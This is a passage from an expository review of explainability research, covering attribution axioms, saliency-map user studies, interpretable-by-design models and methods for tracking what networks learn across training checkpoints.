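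This limit matters to a scientist who wants to know which measurement is important in general, but less to an auditor of one deployed model, who can give up stability and keep a ranking that is faithful and complete for that model. Averaging could even mislead the auditor. If the deployed model uses only the first thermometer, a tie between the two hides that a fault in the second would have no effect.

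### Other axioms and narrower questions

If complete and linear attributions are unreliable, one could choose different axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They consider methods that are complete and linear, give ignored features a score of zero, and change little when the model changes little. For smooth models, they prove that the scores must equal the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder bounded by how sharply the model curves. All such methods therefore agree on linear models, but the bound is too loose to guarantee agreement on strongly curved ones.

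Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and a continuity condition. They directly choose the scores for functions that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Sums of these functions can approximate any continuous model, so their scores determine the model's scores. In one version, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary uniformly between 0 and 1. In the small network at (1, 1), x1 and x2 both score 1. As with RISE, only comparisons between scores are meaningful, since a third input with no effect on the network's output would still score 5/6.

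The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to this version, which isn't complete, but the same problem remains. At x1 = 0.5, the models x1 and 1 - x1 have identical scores for every feature, although the first model's output rises with x1 and the second's falls.

The framework allows a better score for this question, namely the output with the feature slightly raised minus the output with it slightly lowered. This score is linear and takes two queries, and its sign shows which setting gives the higher output. Choosing the scores for boxes thus amounts to choosing the question, which fits the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues to define the task before querying the model.

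Narrower questions can also avoid the computing limits. The computation needed for exact answers grows exponentially, but this matters little when an image has only a few superpixels. The reasoning of Günther and colleagues still applies to direct queries, however. Querying the model at twenty different incomes establishes its decisions at those incomes, but conclusions about the incomes in between require some knowledge of how quickly its output can change with income.

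### Which limits come from depth?

Only Barceló and colleagues' comparison of 6-layer and 36-layer networks directly concerns network depth. The guard puzzle and models A, B and C each need one hidden layer. The collinearity argument needs none, since a model that reads a single thermometer can be linear. For Günther and colleagues, "depth" means the number of successive questions in a decision tree, which limits how complicated the tree's function can be. The number of layers in a network is a poor measure of how complicated its function is, because a deep network can compute a nearly linear function and a wide, shallow one can compute a very irregular function.

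Making a network shallower would therefore not be enough to make its explanations informative. A gradient explanation would be informative at any depth if there were a proven limit on how quickly the network's gradient changes. Such a limit would require a smooth activation function, because the gradient of a ReLU network can jump.

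## Do these explanations help the people who use them?

An explanation with few theoretical guarantees may still help someone find a fault in a model. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) reports one of the best-known examples, an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a tag in the corner of the photograph.

### The horse tag

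Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of people, trains, cars, horses and other subjects. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both were highly accurate, but for a picture of a horse, the deep network's relevance-propagation map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Nobody had noticed the tags, because people rarely look through a whole dataset.

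The researchers then used the map to choose what to edit in the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's "horse" decision and hardly affected the deep network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions.

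Reading maps one at a time is slow, so they also developed a way to sort them, called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link the maps that resemble one another, and use the eigenvalues of the resulting graph to find groups.
4. Show a person the groups that are clearly separate.

For example, suppose six maps form two groups of three, with each map linked only to the other two in its group. The graph's Laplacian matrix has each map's number of links on the diagonal and -1 wherever two maps are linked. Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the number of zeros is the number of separate groups. Real groups overlap a little, so researchers look for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump.

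SpRAy sorted the Fisher-vector classifier's horse pictures into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in portrait-format pictures, and tags in landscape-format pictures. The researchers already knew about the tag from single maps, but SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network that they had missed when looking through maps for all 20 classes. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding, mostly plain blue in those pictures, that software had added at the borders to make them square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

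These faults arose by accident, so they are good evidence that explanations can expose real problems. Researchers can't use them to estimate how often similar faults go unnoticed, because undetected faults can't be counted. To measure that, researchers have to plant a fault and see whether people find it.

### Faults that users don't suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted faults in networks that estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. They did this by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the same signal to images of other classes switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than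 10% of the time.

When the test images contained the tag, the maps for the faulty networks highlighted it fairly well. On hand X-rays, their structural similarity to a map showing only the tag was about 0.66 for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and 0.81 for guided backpropagation. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. For sound networks, the similarity was between 0.41 and 0.63 on the two X-ray tasks. Guided backpropagation scored highest on both tasks, as expected, because it partly redraws the input image whatever the network has learned. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

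A user who doesn't suspect a tag may only look at images without one. On hand X-rays without a tag, the maps for the faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for every method except guided backpropagation. The study counts this as weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But the user has only one network and can't tell from its maps that a sound network's would be different.

The study also had 200 people rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, scores from concept activation vectors, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or, in the control condition, only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

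| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only concept activation vectors led people to clearly reject the faulty model, and only when people had been warned. Still, "ineffective" is a little too strong a word for these results. Among people who had no warning, SmoothGrad and concept activation vectors lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4, so people doubted the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. The influential training images lowered the ratings of both models equally, which made people more cautious without helping them tell the two apart.

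*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may help users detect unknown faults. It too compares explanations from faulty and sound models. Users can notice a fault only if these explanations differ measurably, and they must also recognise which explanation indicates the fault.

Doctors using saliency maps face a similar difficulty. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes how Saporta, Lungren, Rajpurkar and colleagues tested how accurately seven widely used saliency methods identified signs of ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from X-rays. The article concludes that the approach is not ready for use. A low score on a localisation test doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful to the model, but a map that misses the disease doesn't help a doctor find it.

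### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its answers. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether attribution maps help people do this. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then guessed its predictions for seven new ones. Depending on their group, they studied the images with no maps, with maps from one of six attribution methods, or with control maps that marked eye-catching areas without using the network. Nobody saw maps while guessing, so the maps could not give away the answers.

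There were three tasks:

- Huskies and wolves: the network had learned to judge by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- Leaves: the network distinguished two plant families whose leaves can't be told apart by shape.
- Foxes: the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the pictures were ones it had got wrong.

The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, averaged over the three tests.

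| Maps shown while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Control maps | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Plain gradient | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 80 | 57 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | 83 | 59 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Occlusion | 75 | 83 | 55 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved people's guesses about huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so for leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. Each group had only about 30 people, so the small differences between methods on the leaves task don't justify a ranking.

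Looking for a reason, Colin and colleagues found that the methods' scores on the deletion test did not predict how much they helped people. Some of the most faithful methods by that measure helped least. A better predictor was how similar the highlighted areas looked in the two classes. A map can show that the network used a fox's ears without showing what about the ears mattered, such as whether they were pointed or round. For the husky network, showing the location is enough because people can easily tell snow from grass. But this explanation rests on a correlation across only three tasks, and the fox task was also unusual in that the network's mistakes may follow no simple rule. In that case, no explanation could teach people to predict them from 15 examples.

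The six methods also produce maps that differ in sharpness and complexity, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by simulating both the data and the classifier. Their 200 participants saw line graphs with highlighting that overlapped the stretch that determined the classifier's answer by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the classifier's answers for 20 more with the highlighting still visible. The graphs had no real-world meaning, so participants couldn't use common sense to predict the answers.

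People predicted less accurately when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was 100% correct, but they did no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A method that gains a few points on a faithfulness benchmark may therefore make no difference to its users, though a small benefit at the top of the range is still possible. With less correct highlighting, fewer people worked out the rule, rather than everyone doing slightly worse. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance.

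Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. Users therefore can't rely on their own sense of having understood when an explanation is partly wrong.

### What researchers test and what practitioners report

Experiments like these are rare in machine-learning research. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 617 explainability papers from three major conferences (ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed new methods, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included user studies. Only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve.

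A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the papers by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). Such errors matter more for the survey's small percentages than for its large ones. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of the papers without user studies, the measured rate would be 12% even if no paper had one. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

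Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 24 (70.6%) had used feature attribution, across 16 techniques. Respondents most often chose a method because it was easy to implement (18 people) or popular (16), while 10 mentioned rigorous research behind it. Most respondents (26, or 76.5%) said explanations had helped them at least moderately. But 15 (44.1%) said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 8 had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it.

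Of the 34 people, 26 found explanations helpful and 15 did not know how to check them, so at least seven must have been in both groups. Their explanations may still have been good, but in Baer and colleagues' experiment people's impressions were a poor guide to their understanding. The sample is small, so each person accounts for about three percentage points. The paper acknowledges that people who liked explanations may also have been more willing to take part.

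The paper concludes that researchers should spend less effort on new methods and more on defining what explanations are for. In one of its examples, a saliency map correctly marks a lesion on a mammogram, but if the radiologist has already seen the lesion, the map adds no information about the diagnosis or what to do next. One objection is that deep learning also advanced through trial and error, and theory came later. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep-learning researchers could see their predictions improving, whereas explainability has no comparably clear measure of progress. User studies could provide one for a particular task, but the results for foxes and huskies suggest that success on one task may not carry over to another.

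### Models that are interpretable by design

Because of these problems, Rudin argues against using black boxes wherever the stakes are high. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and users can't tell where. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises the objection that post-hoc methods only approximate a model's behaviour and give no direct access to its mechanism. Rudin also argues that for data with meaningful columns, such as criminal records, a simple model is often about as accurate as a complicated one, so a black box brings little benefit.

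This argument is strongest when the explanation is meant to justify a decision about a person, and weaker when it is used for debugging. The map that highlighted the horse tag didn't have to describe the whole classifier, because the researchers could check whether the tag affected the classification by editing pictures.

People don't necessarily understand a readable model either. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people a model of bicycle rentals that they had made worse by training it on less data. The model was interpretable by design, with graphs showing how each feature changed the prediction. After practising with feedback, participants answered only about 48% of questions about the model correctly (guessing would give 20%) and identified the regions where it went wrong about 33% of the time (guessing would give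 17%). They predicted rentals better than the model, with an average error of 99 bicycles compared with 121. But everyone saw the graphs, so this preliminary study can't separate the effect of the graphs from that of feedback and common sense. A chatbot that answered questions about the model helped no more than a written list of answers.

The main reply to Rudin is that large models have had no interpretable alternative. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible but accept that many modern models, including language models, have no known interpretable design, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools.

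Guide Labs is trying to change that with Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The paper's last author, Julius Adebayo, also led the 2022 study of planted faults. To train the model, the company built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used them to label over a trillion tokens of text. Between the transformer's layers and its output, they added a module that expresses the final vector as a sum of concept vectors and a remainder. Each token's score is therefore an exact sum of their contributions. If "medicine" contributes 3 to a word's score, "informal speech" contributes -1 and the remainder contributes 0.5, the score is 2.5. Suppressing "medicine" lowers it to -0.5.

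Steerling-8B also learns by filling in masked tokens, so removing a word doesn't create the off-distribution problem that affects occlusion and Shapley values.

Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. By the researchers' own measures, the models also became more interpretable with more training computation.

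These results weaken the claim that a large language model can't be built with interpretability in mind. But they don't yet provide what Rudin originally argued for, a model whose whole logic a person can follow. The exact sum begins only after the transformer's layers have computed how strongly each concept is present, and those layers are as hard to follow as any other transformer's. The remainder can also contain information that no label describes.

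### Explaining a model and explaining the world

Scientists often want to learn about the world from a model, for instance which features of a brain scan are related to a disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use three cases to argue that a faithful explanation of an accurate model is not enough for this. An accurate model can reach its predictions in a different way from how the world produces the outcomes.

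DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the image and on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers indicated the source, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps were faithful to the networks, but they highlighted markers in the same way as diseased lung, so the researchers needed to know about X-rays to tell which was irrelevant to the disease.

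In the second case, the shortcut works everywhere. Suppose technicians position sick patients differently from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can study. A model that uses position and a model that uses signs of the disease will make the same predictions on all the available data, so further testing on that data cannot distinguish them. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the models, but researchers would have to create or seek out that case, and they would only know to do so if they already suspected that position matters.

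The third case involves no shortcuts. Two models give the correct output for every possible input, but only one produces it by the same process as the world. Both models can have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who has the model that matches the world's process, and believes its explanation describes the world, has a true belief only by luck, because the same evidence would have supported a false belief if the scientist had been given the other model.

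One could instead build known causes into the model. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation would then describe something real, but point out that the scientist supplied that knowledge rather than learning it from the model.

Their conclusion is that explanations can still suggest hypotheses. For example, a model might predict tides by adding up repeating cycles learned from past records. A faithful explanation would show a strong cycle of about 12.4 hours, but not the role of gravity. An astronomer would recognise the cycle as half a lunar day and have a reason to investigate the moon. For an engineer who only wants to know why the model predicted a high tide at noon, the cycle is enough.

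## Can the same methods be applied throughout training?

An explanation of a finished network can show that it relies on a feature, but not when in training that reliance began. If the developers saved checkpoints, researchers can look for the moment by explaining every checkpoint in the same way:

1. Choose a set of inputs and keep it the same for every checkpoint.
2. Run the same explanation method on each input at each checkpoint.
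3. Reduce every explanation to a few numbers, such as the share of the attribution that falls on one object.
4. Average the numbers over the inputs and plot them against training time.

Because the inputs and the method stay the same throughout training, a change in the results should come from the weights. Fixed inputs matter most for networks that play games, since a network's own play determines which situations it encounters. An untrained network loses quickly and never reaches the later stages of a game.

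### The Breakout experiment

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick disappears when the ball hits it. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall. The ball then gets above the wall and hits many bricks in a row before it returns to the paddle.

Lapuschkin and colleagues, who found the horse tag, also studied how networks learn this strategy. Their network takes the last four frames of the game as input and estimates the long-term reward of each possible action. They trained six such networks for 200 epochs of 100,000 weight updates each, and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. They gave every checkpoint the same recorded frames, 500 from the early phase and 500 from the late phase of a game played by a fully trained network. Even the earliest checkpoints therefore processed frames with finished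 tunnels, which they could not have produced themselves.

Relevance propagation then traced the score of the preferred action back to the pixels. For each object, the researchers computed

r = (relevance on the object / relevance on the whole frame) × (area of the frame / area of the object)

If the ball's region covers 1% of the frame and receives 5% of the relevance, r is 5. A value of 1 means the object's share of the relevance equals its share of the frame. Dividing by the total is necessary because relevance adds up to the predicted reward, which is higher for better-trained networks, so the raw scores would rise everywhere with training.

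Relevance on the ball rose first, before the networks could play, and relevance on the paddle rose a few epochs later. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this order to the ball being easier to link to reward, since its movement directly signals a change in the score while the paddle affects only later rewards. Relevance on the tunnel began to rise after 40 to 50 epochs and levelled off at about epoch 80.

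They then changed the training setup. The "replay memory" in the table stores the past game situations from which training draws its examples. It normally holds a million situations.

| Change | Effect on relevance |
|---|---|
| One convolutional layer fewer, and fewer neurons | Ball and paddle rise about five epochs later; the tunnel rises in two stages and ends higher |
| One fully connected layer instead of two | Ball and paddle rise very early; the tunnel never becomes important |
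| Replay memory of 50,000 | The tunnel rises earlier and more gradually, but ends lower |
| Replay memory of five million | The tunnel rises later and more abruptly, and ends higher |

The largest memory probably causes the delay because it keeps situations from early, poorly played games much longer. The network with one fully connected layer also played badly, returning the ball only about three times in four.

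When Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the analysis with the plain gradient, the tunnel received no weight at any epoch, and the brightest pixels lay around the ball instead of on it. They conclude that gradients can't reveal the change of strategy. But both methods could be right, because a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a pixel, while relevance measures the pixel's share of the output.

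The relevance maps also have weaknesses. The researchers used a first-layer rule that ignores brightness so that black pixels, including those in the empty tunnel, could receive relevance. Each first-layer filter covers 8 by 8 pixels, so some of the tunnel's relevance may belong to the bricks or the ball beside it. In the higher layers they used the positive-only rule, which Sixt and colleagues found to be almost insensitive to the choice of class even in a six-layer network. The maps probably reflect what activates the early layers more than why the network chose one action over another.

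Attempts to dig tunnels began to appear in the networks' play at about epoch 40, which supports the timing. A more direct test of the maps would be to fill in the tunnel in the recorded frames and measure how much the predicted reward changes.

### Checking attention profiles against behaviour

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) adds behavioural tests to its relevance analysis. It cites a 2020 finding by Atrey and colleagues that researchers had experimentally verified only 7% of the claims they based on saliency maps of game-playing agents. For each checkpoint, the paper computes an "attention profile", which is the share of relevance on each object, averaged over 50 fixed inputs, and is unrelated to the attention layers of transformers. The profile doesn't correct for an object's area, so a wall of bricks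 can score highly just because it is large, but size can't explain a difference between two networks on the same frames.

In networks trained to play Breakout with four learning algorithms, the ball and paddle always gained relevance early, before the scores improved. The share of relevance on the bricks then climbed to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn from a replay memory, but stayed near 20% for A2C and PPO, which don't use one.

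This difference predicted which networks would do badly when Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their score, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks affected none of them. QR-DQN had scored about the same as A2C and PPO in the normal game, so that score alone would not have revealed the problem.

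In a second experiment, Pong had a second ball that had no effect on the reward. The networks still gave this ball some relevance. When they could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the useless one. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change the networks' preferences.

The third experiment used a simulated arm that had to press the button matching a colour on a screen. The arm's own joint angles and forces received more relevance than the visual input. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the networks had memorised where the buttons were, so they trained others with buttons that moved. The buttons received significantly more relevance in these networks, but the networks performed far worse, with an average score of -4.5 compared with 76.4 for the originals. The result shows that training conditions affect how relevance is distributed across the inputs, but it is weaker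 evidence that the original networks had overfitted. A more direct test would be to move the buttons in front of the original networks and see whether they miss.

Beylier and colleagues used the positive-only rule for the games too, but they also found their main Breakout and Pong results with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method. The analysis is still limited because someone has to define the objects in advance. A network may depend on a relation, such as the distance between ball and paddle, that belongs to neither object.

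### Gradients in a network that classifies elliptic curves

The same approach works on data that contain no objects. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026) describes a network that classifies elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ - x + 1, by rank. Curves of rank 0 have finitely many solutions in fractions, and curves of rank 1 have infinitely many. The network's input is a list of 1,229 numbers, one for each prime p below 10,000. Each number measures how far the count of solutions in arithmetic modulo p is from its typical value. The network predicted the rank correctly for 99.88% of new curves.

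For each rank, the tutorial averages the gradient of the class score with respect to each prime's number over all the test curves that the network assigned to that rank, then divides the averages by the largest of them in absolute value. After the first epoch, the result looked like noise. By the fourth, it was a smooth wave with opposite signs for the two ranks. By the seventh, it was concentrated on primes below about 2,000, where the average inputs for the two ranks differ most. Mathematicians already knew of this pattern, which they call "murmurations". Howard and colleagues caution that the network weighted the region where the known signal is strongest and did not independently discover murmurations.

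The rescaling limits what these curves can show. Suppose the gradients for a small and a large prime are both 1 at one checkpoint, and 10 and 1 at a later one. After rescaling, they go from (1, 1) to (1, 0.1). The large prime seems to have lost importance, although the network is as sensitive to it as before. The inputs also vary slightly between checkpoints, because a curve that the network reclassifies moves from one average to the other.

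### Neurons that change their role

Following a single neuron is harder than following an object, because the neuron may respond to something quite different a few epochs later. Park and colleagues built ConceptEvo to put neurons from different checkpoints, and even from different networks, on one map. The method has three steps:

1. In a fully trained reference network, find the ten images that activate each neuron most, and place neurons that share images close together.
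2. Give each image a position, so that a neuron's position is roughly the average of its images' positions.
3. Place every neuron from another checkpoint or network at the average position of its own top ten images.

Suppose pictures of wheels lie near (4, 1) and pictures of dogs near (0, 3). If half the images that activate a neuron most strongly are wheels and half are dogs, the neuron is placed at their average, (2, 2). If only dogs activate it strongly later in training, it moves to (0, 3). In one network, a neuron that first responded to dark backgrounds later responded to circles with a dark centre, and finally to heads with a dark eye.

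To check the map, Park and colleagues asked 260 people to pick out the neurons with a common theme from groups of six. Agreement with ConceptEvo was 0.90 within one network and 0.86 across networks and epochs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the map has the same weakness as top-activating images, since it ignores weaker responses.

ConceptEvo also estimates which changes matter for a class, using the directional derivative from concept activation vectors. For "bow tie", the important changes included one from orange circles to hands. More than 70% of the bow-tie pictures showed a person wearing one. To test these estimates, Park and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with those from an earlier checkpoint. Accuracy fell most when they reverted the changes ConceptEvo ranked highest, and sometimes rose when they reverted those it ranked lowest. Part of the fall may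 occur because later layers receive a mixture of old and new activations that never occurred in training. But this mixture would affect all the groups of neurons, so it doesn't easily explain the differences between them.

Developers can use the map to spot a failing training run. Park and colleagues trained a VGG16 network with a learning rate (the size of each weight update) five times too high. They measured how widely its neurons were spread over the map, using a form of entropy in which higher values mean more varied concepts. The entropy fell from 1.89 at epoch 3 to 1.48 at epoch 12 and -1.80 at epoch 13, and 40 more epochs of training did not repair the damage. The entropy of an Inception network trained with too high a learning rate fell only to 1.32 and then recovered. Placing a new checkpoint on the map takes less than an hour, so developers could do it during training and stop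 a run that has little chance of recovering.

Their finding that a VGG16 seemed to change its concepts more slowly when it overfitted its training data is less certain. While training accuracy rose from about 25% to 50%, the overfitted network's neurons moved 7% less far than those of a well-trained network, and from 50% to 75% they moved 39% less far. The first gap is small enough that it could be ordinary variation between runs.

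### Reading a language model's layers during training

*LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents a web tool that shows what each layer of a language model would predict at each stage of training. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to the vectors of earlier layers. For Pythia-70M, a small model, the tool covers 38 public checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000.

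For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", the probability of "Tokyo" stayed near zero until about step 1,000, and "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000. It lost that place for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000, when the common word "the" became more likely for a time. The probability of "Tokyo" was only 0.030 at step 32,000 but recovered to 0.082 by the end. "Tokyo" was the top prediction at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints, but someone with only the checkpoints from steps 8,000 and 143,000 would have concluded that the model learned the fact once and kept it.

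Early in training, the model mostly predicted common tokens whatever the prompt. At step 64, five of them (the comma, "the", the colon, the line break and "and") made up 67% of the top predictions across all layers and positions in 16 prompts. By step 512, their share was 36%. The model then began to produce correct answers, roughly in order of difficulty: simple code at step 1,000, common phrases at 2,000 to 3,000, "Tokyo" at 8,000 and "Washington" at 32,000. With so few prompts, this order is only suggestive.

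In the finished model, "Tokyo" was the top prediction only in the last two of six layers. The top predictions in layers 3 and 4 were "business" and "capital". This does not show that the model works out the fact in layer 5, because the final readout may be the wrong way to read earlier layers, as in Chlenski and colleagues' comparison of models. Okada and colleagues warn that their tool's numerical accuracy does not make intermediate predictions reliable interpretations.

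### Real changes and false ones

A measurement method can become less accurate as training goes on. Okada and colleagues tested a compressed version of the models that stores each weight in 8 bits. Its top predictions at the final layer agreed with the full model's 88% of the time at step 8,000, but only 52% at step 143,000, because the weights become harder to compress during training. A researcher using the compressed models would have seen predictions change for reasons unrelated to learning. Okada and colleagues use 16 bits, which gave full agreement.

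The network's output for the baseline can also change during training. Integrated gradients divides the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline among the input pixels. Suppose the output for a photograph is 2 at two successive checkpoints, but the output for the baseline, a black image, rises from 0 to 1. The total attribution for the photograph then falls from 2 to 1, even though the network's output for it hasn't changed.

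Noise in the maps can be larger than the change between checkpoints. For example, the ball's share of a SmoothGrad map might be 0.20 at one checkpoint and 0.22 at the next, while repeating the calculation with new random noise typically shifts it by 0.03. One frame isn't enough to tell whether the share rose. Averaging over 500 frames reduces the noise to about 0.001, which is small enough to detect a rise of 0.02. The plain gradient involves no random draws, but if it is as erratic as in very deep plain networks, a small weight update could change one image's map considerably while barely changing the output.

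Using more frames doesn't reduce the uncertainty from differences between training runs, because every frame in a run depends on the same weights. If the ball's share varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of six runs still has a standard error of 0.02. Some findings don't hold when the random seed changes. Biderman and colleagues describe work by Tigges and colleagues that tracked groups of cooperating components in language models across checkpoints and model sizes. The overall mechanism for a task stayed much the same, but the neurons involved kept changing. A claim about a specific neuron may therefore hold for only one run, or for only part of it.

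Averages can also hide real changes. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kangaslahti and colleagues that a smooth average loss curve can hide sudden improvements in individual skills, which appear only when researchers split the loss by type of example. Averaging attributions over varied inputs could hide changes in the same way.

### Methods that would miss the learning

If a method's maps hardly depend on the weights, they will look the same throughout training however much the network learns. The parameter randomisation test checks for this by replacing weights with random ones. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, object that it is hard to know how an explanation should respond to such an artificial change. They use real checkpoints instead, and score each method on two properties:

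- Consistency: the average similarity between the maps for an image and for an altered copy (flipped, rotated or recoloured, for example) that the network classifies in the same way. They undo any flip or rotation before comparing the maps.
- Sensitivity: one minus the average similarity between two maps when the prediction has changed, either because the image is altered or because the second map comes from an earlier checkpoint.

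The COSE score is the harmonic mean of the two:

COSE = 2 × sensitivity × consistency / (sensitivity + consistency)

A method with a consistency of 0.8 and a sensitivity of 0.5 scores about 0.62. A blank map, with the same value at every pixel of every image, has perfect consistency but no sensitivity, so it scores 0. Random noise has high sensitivity but almost no consistency, so it scores close to 0. This score improves on the randomisation test, which noise can pass.

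Daroya and colleagues compared seven methods on convolutional networks and transformers with five image datasets. Grad-CAM scored best in 65% of the settings, but it averaged 64.7% overall, barely above the 63.2% of BlurIG, a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image. SmoothGrad averaged 57.9%. The researchers also compared each checkpoint's maps with those of the finished network. For Grad-CAM and LIME, the similarity rose with the network's accuracy. For Guided IG, another version of integrated gradients, similarity and accuracy were not significantly related.

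COSE's sensitivity score counts only checkpoints where the prediction differs. It therefore omits a picture that a network labels "horse" throughout training, even if the network relies on the tag at first and on the animal later. A study of training should detect this kind of change. The rising similarity is also weak evidence that a map tracks what the network has learned, since later checkpoints have both higher accuracy and weights closer to the final ones.

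### Induction heads and the cause of a change

Comparing a series of checkpoints can show that two things changed together, but not that one caused the other. One example involves induction heads, which are attention heads in language models that continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" appears again, the head gives most of its attention to the token that followed the first "Mrs", which raises the score of "Dalloway". To look for such heads at a checkpoint, researchers can give the model a random list of tokens twice in a row. The order is meaningless, so the model can predict the second copy only by looking back at the first.

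Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly, early in training. According to Biderman and colleagues, Olsson's group also found that in-context learning, the ability to use information from earlier in the prompt, improves as the heads form. The heads may cause the improvement, but another component that forms at the same time could be responsible. More closely spaced checkpoints would not rule this out if that component and the heads always appear together.

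One test is to switch off the heads at each checkpoint. If in-context learning then gets worse, the model was using them at that point in training. This doesn't show that the heads were necessary for the ability to develop, because another mechanism might have supported it if they had never formed.

A stronger test is to change when the heads form. Suppose they normally appear at step 2,000 and in-context learning improves at step 2,100. The researchers train a new copy of the model with a penalty that keeps the heads from forming until step 5,000. If in-context learning then improves at step 5,100, the heads probably help cause the improvement. If it still improves at step 2,100, they aren't necessary. The penalty might slow all learning, so the researchers also need to check that skills unrelated to repetition develop at the usual steps.

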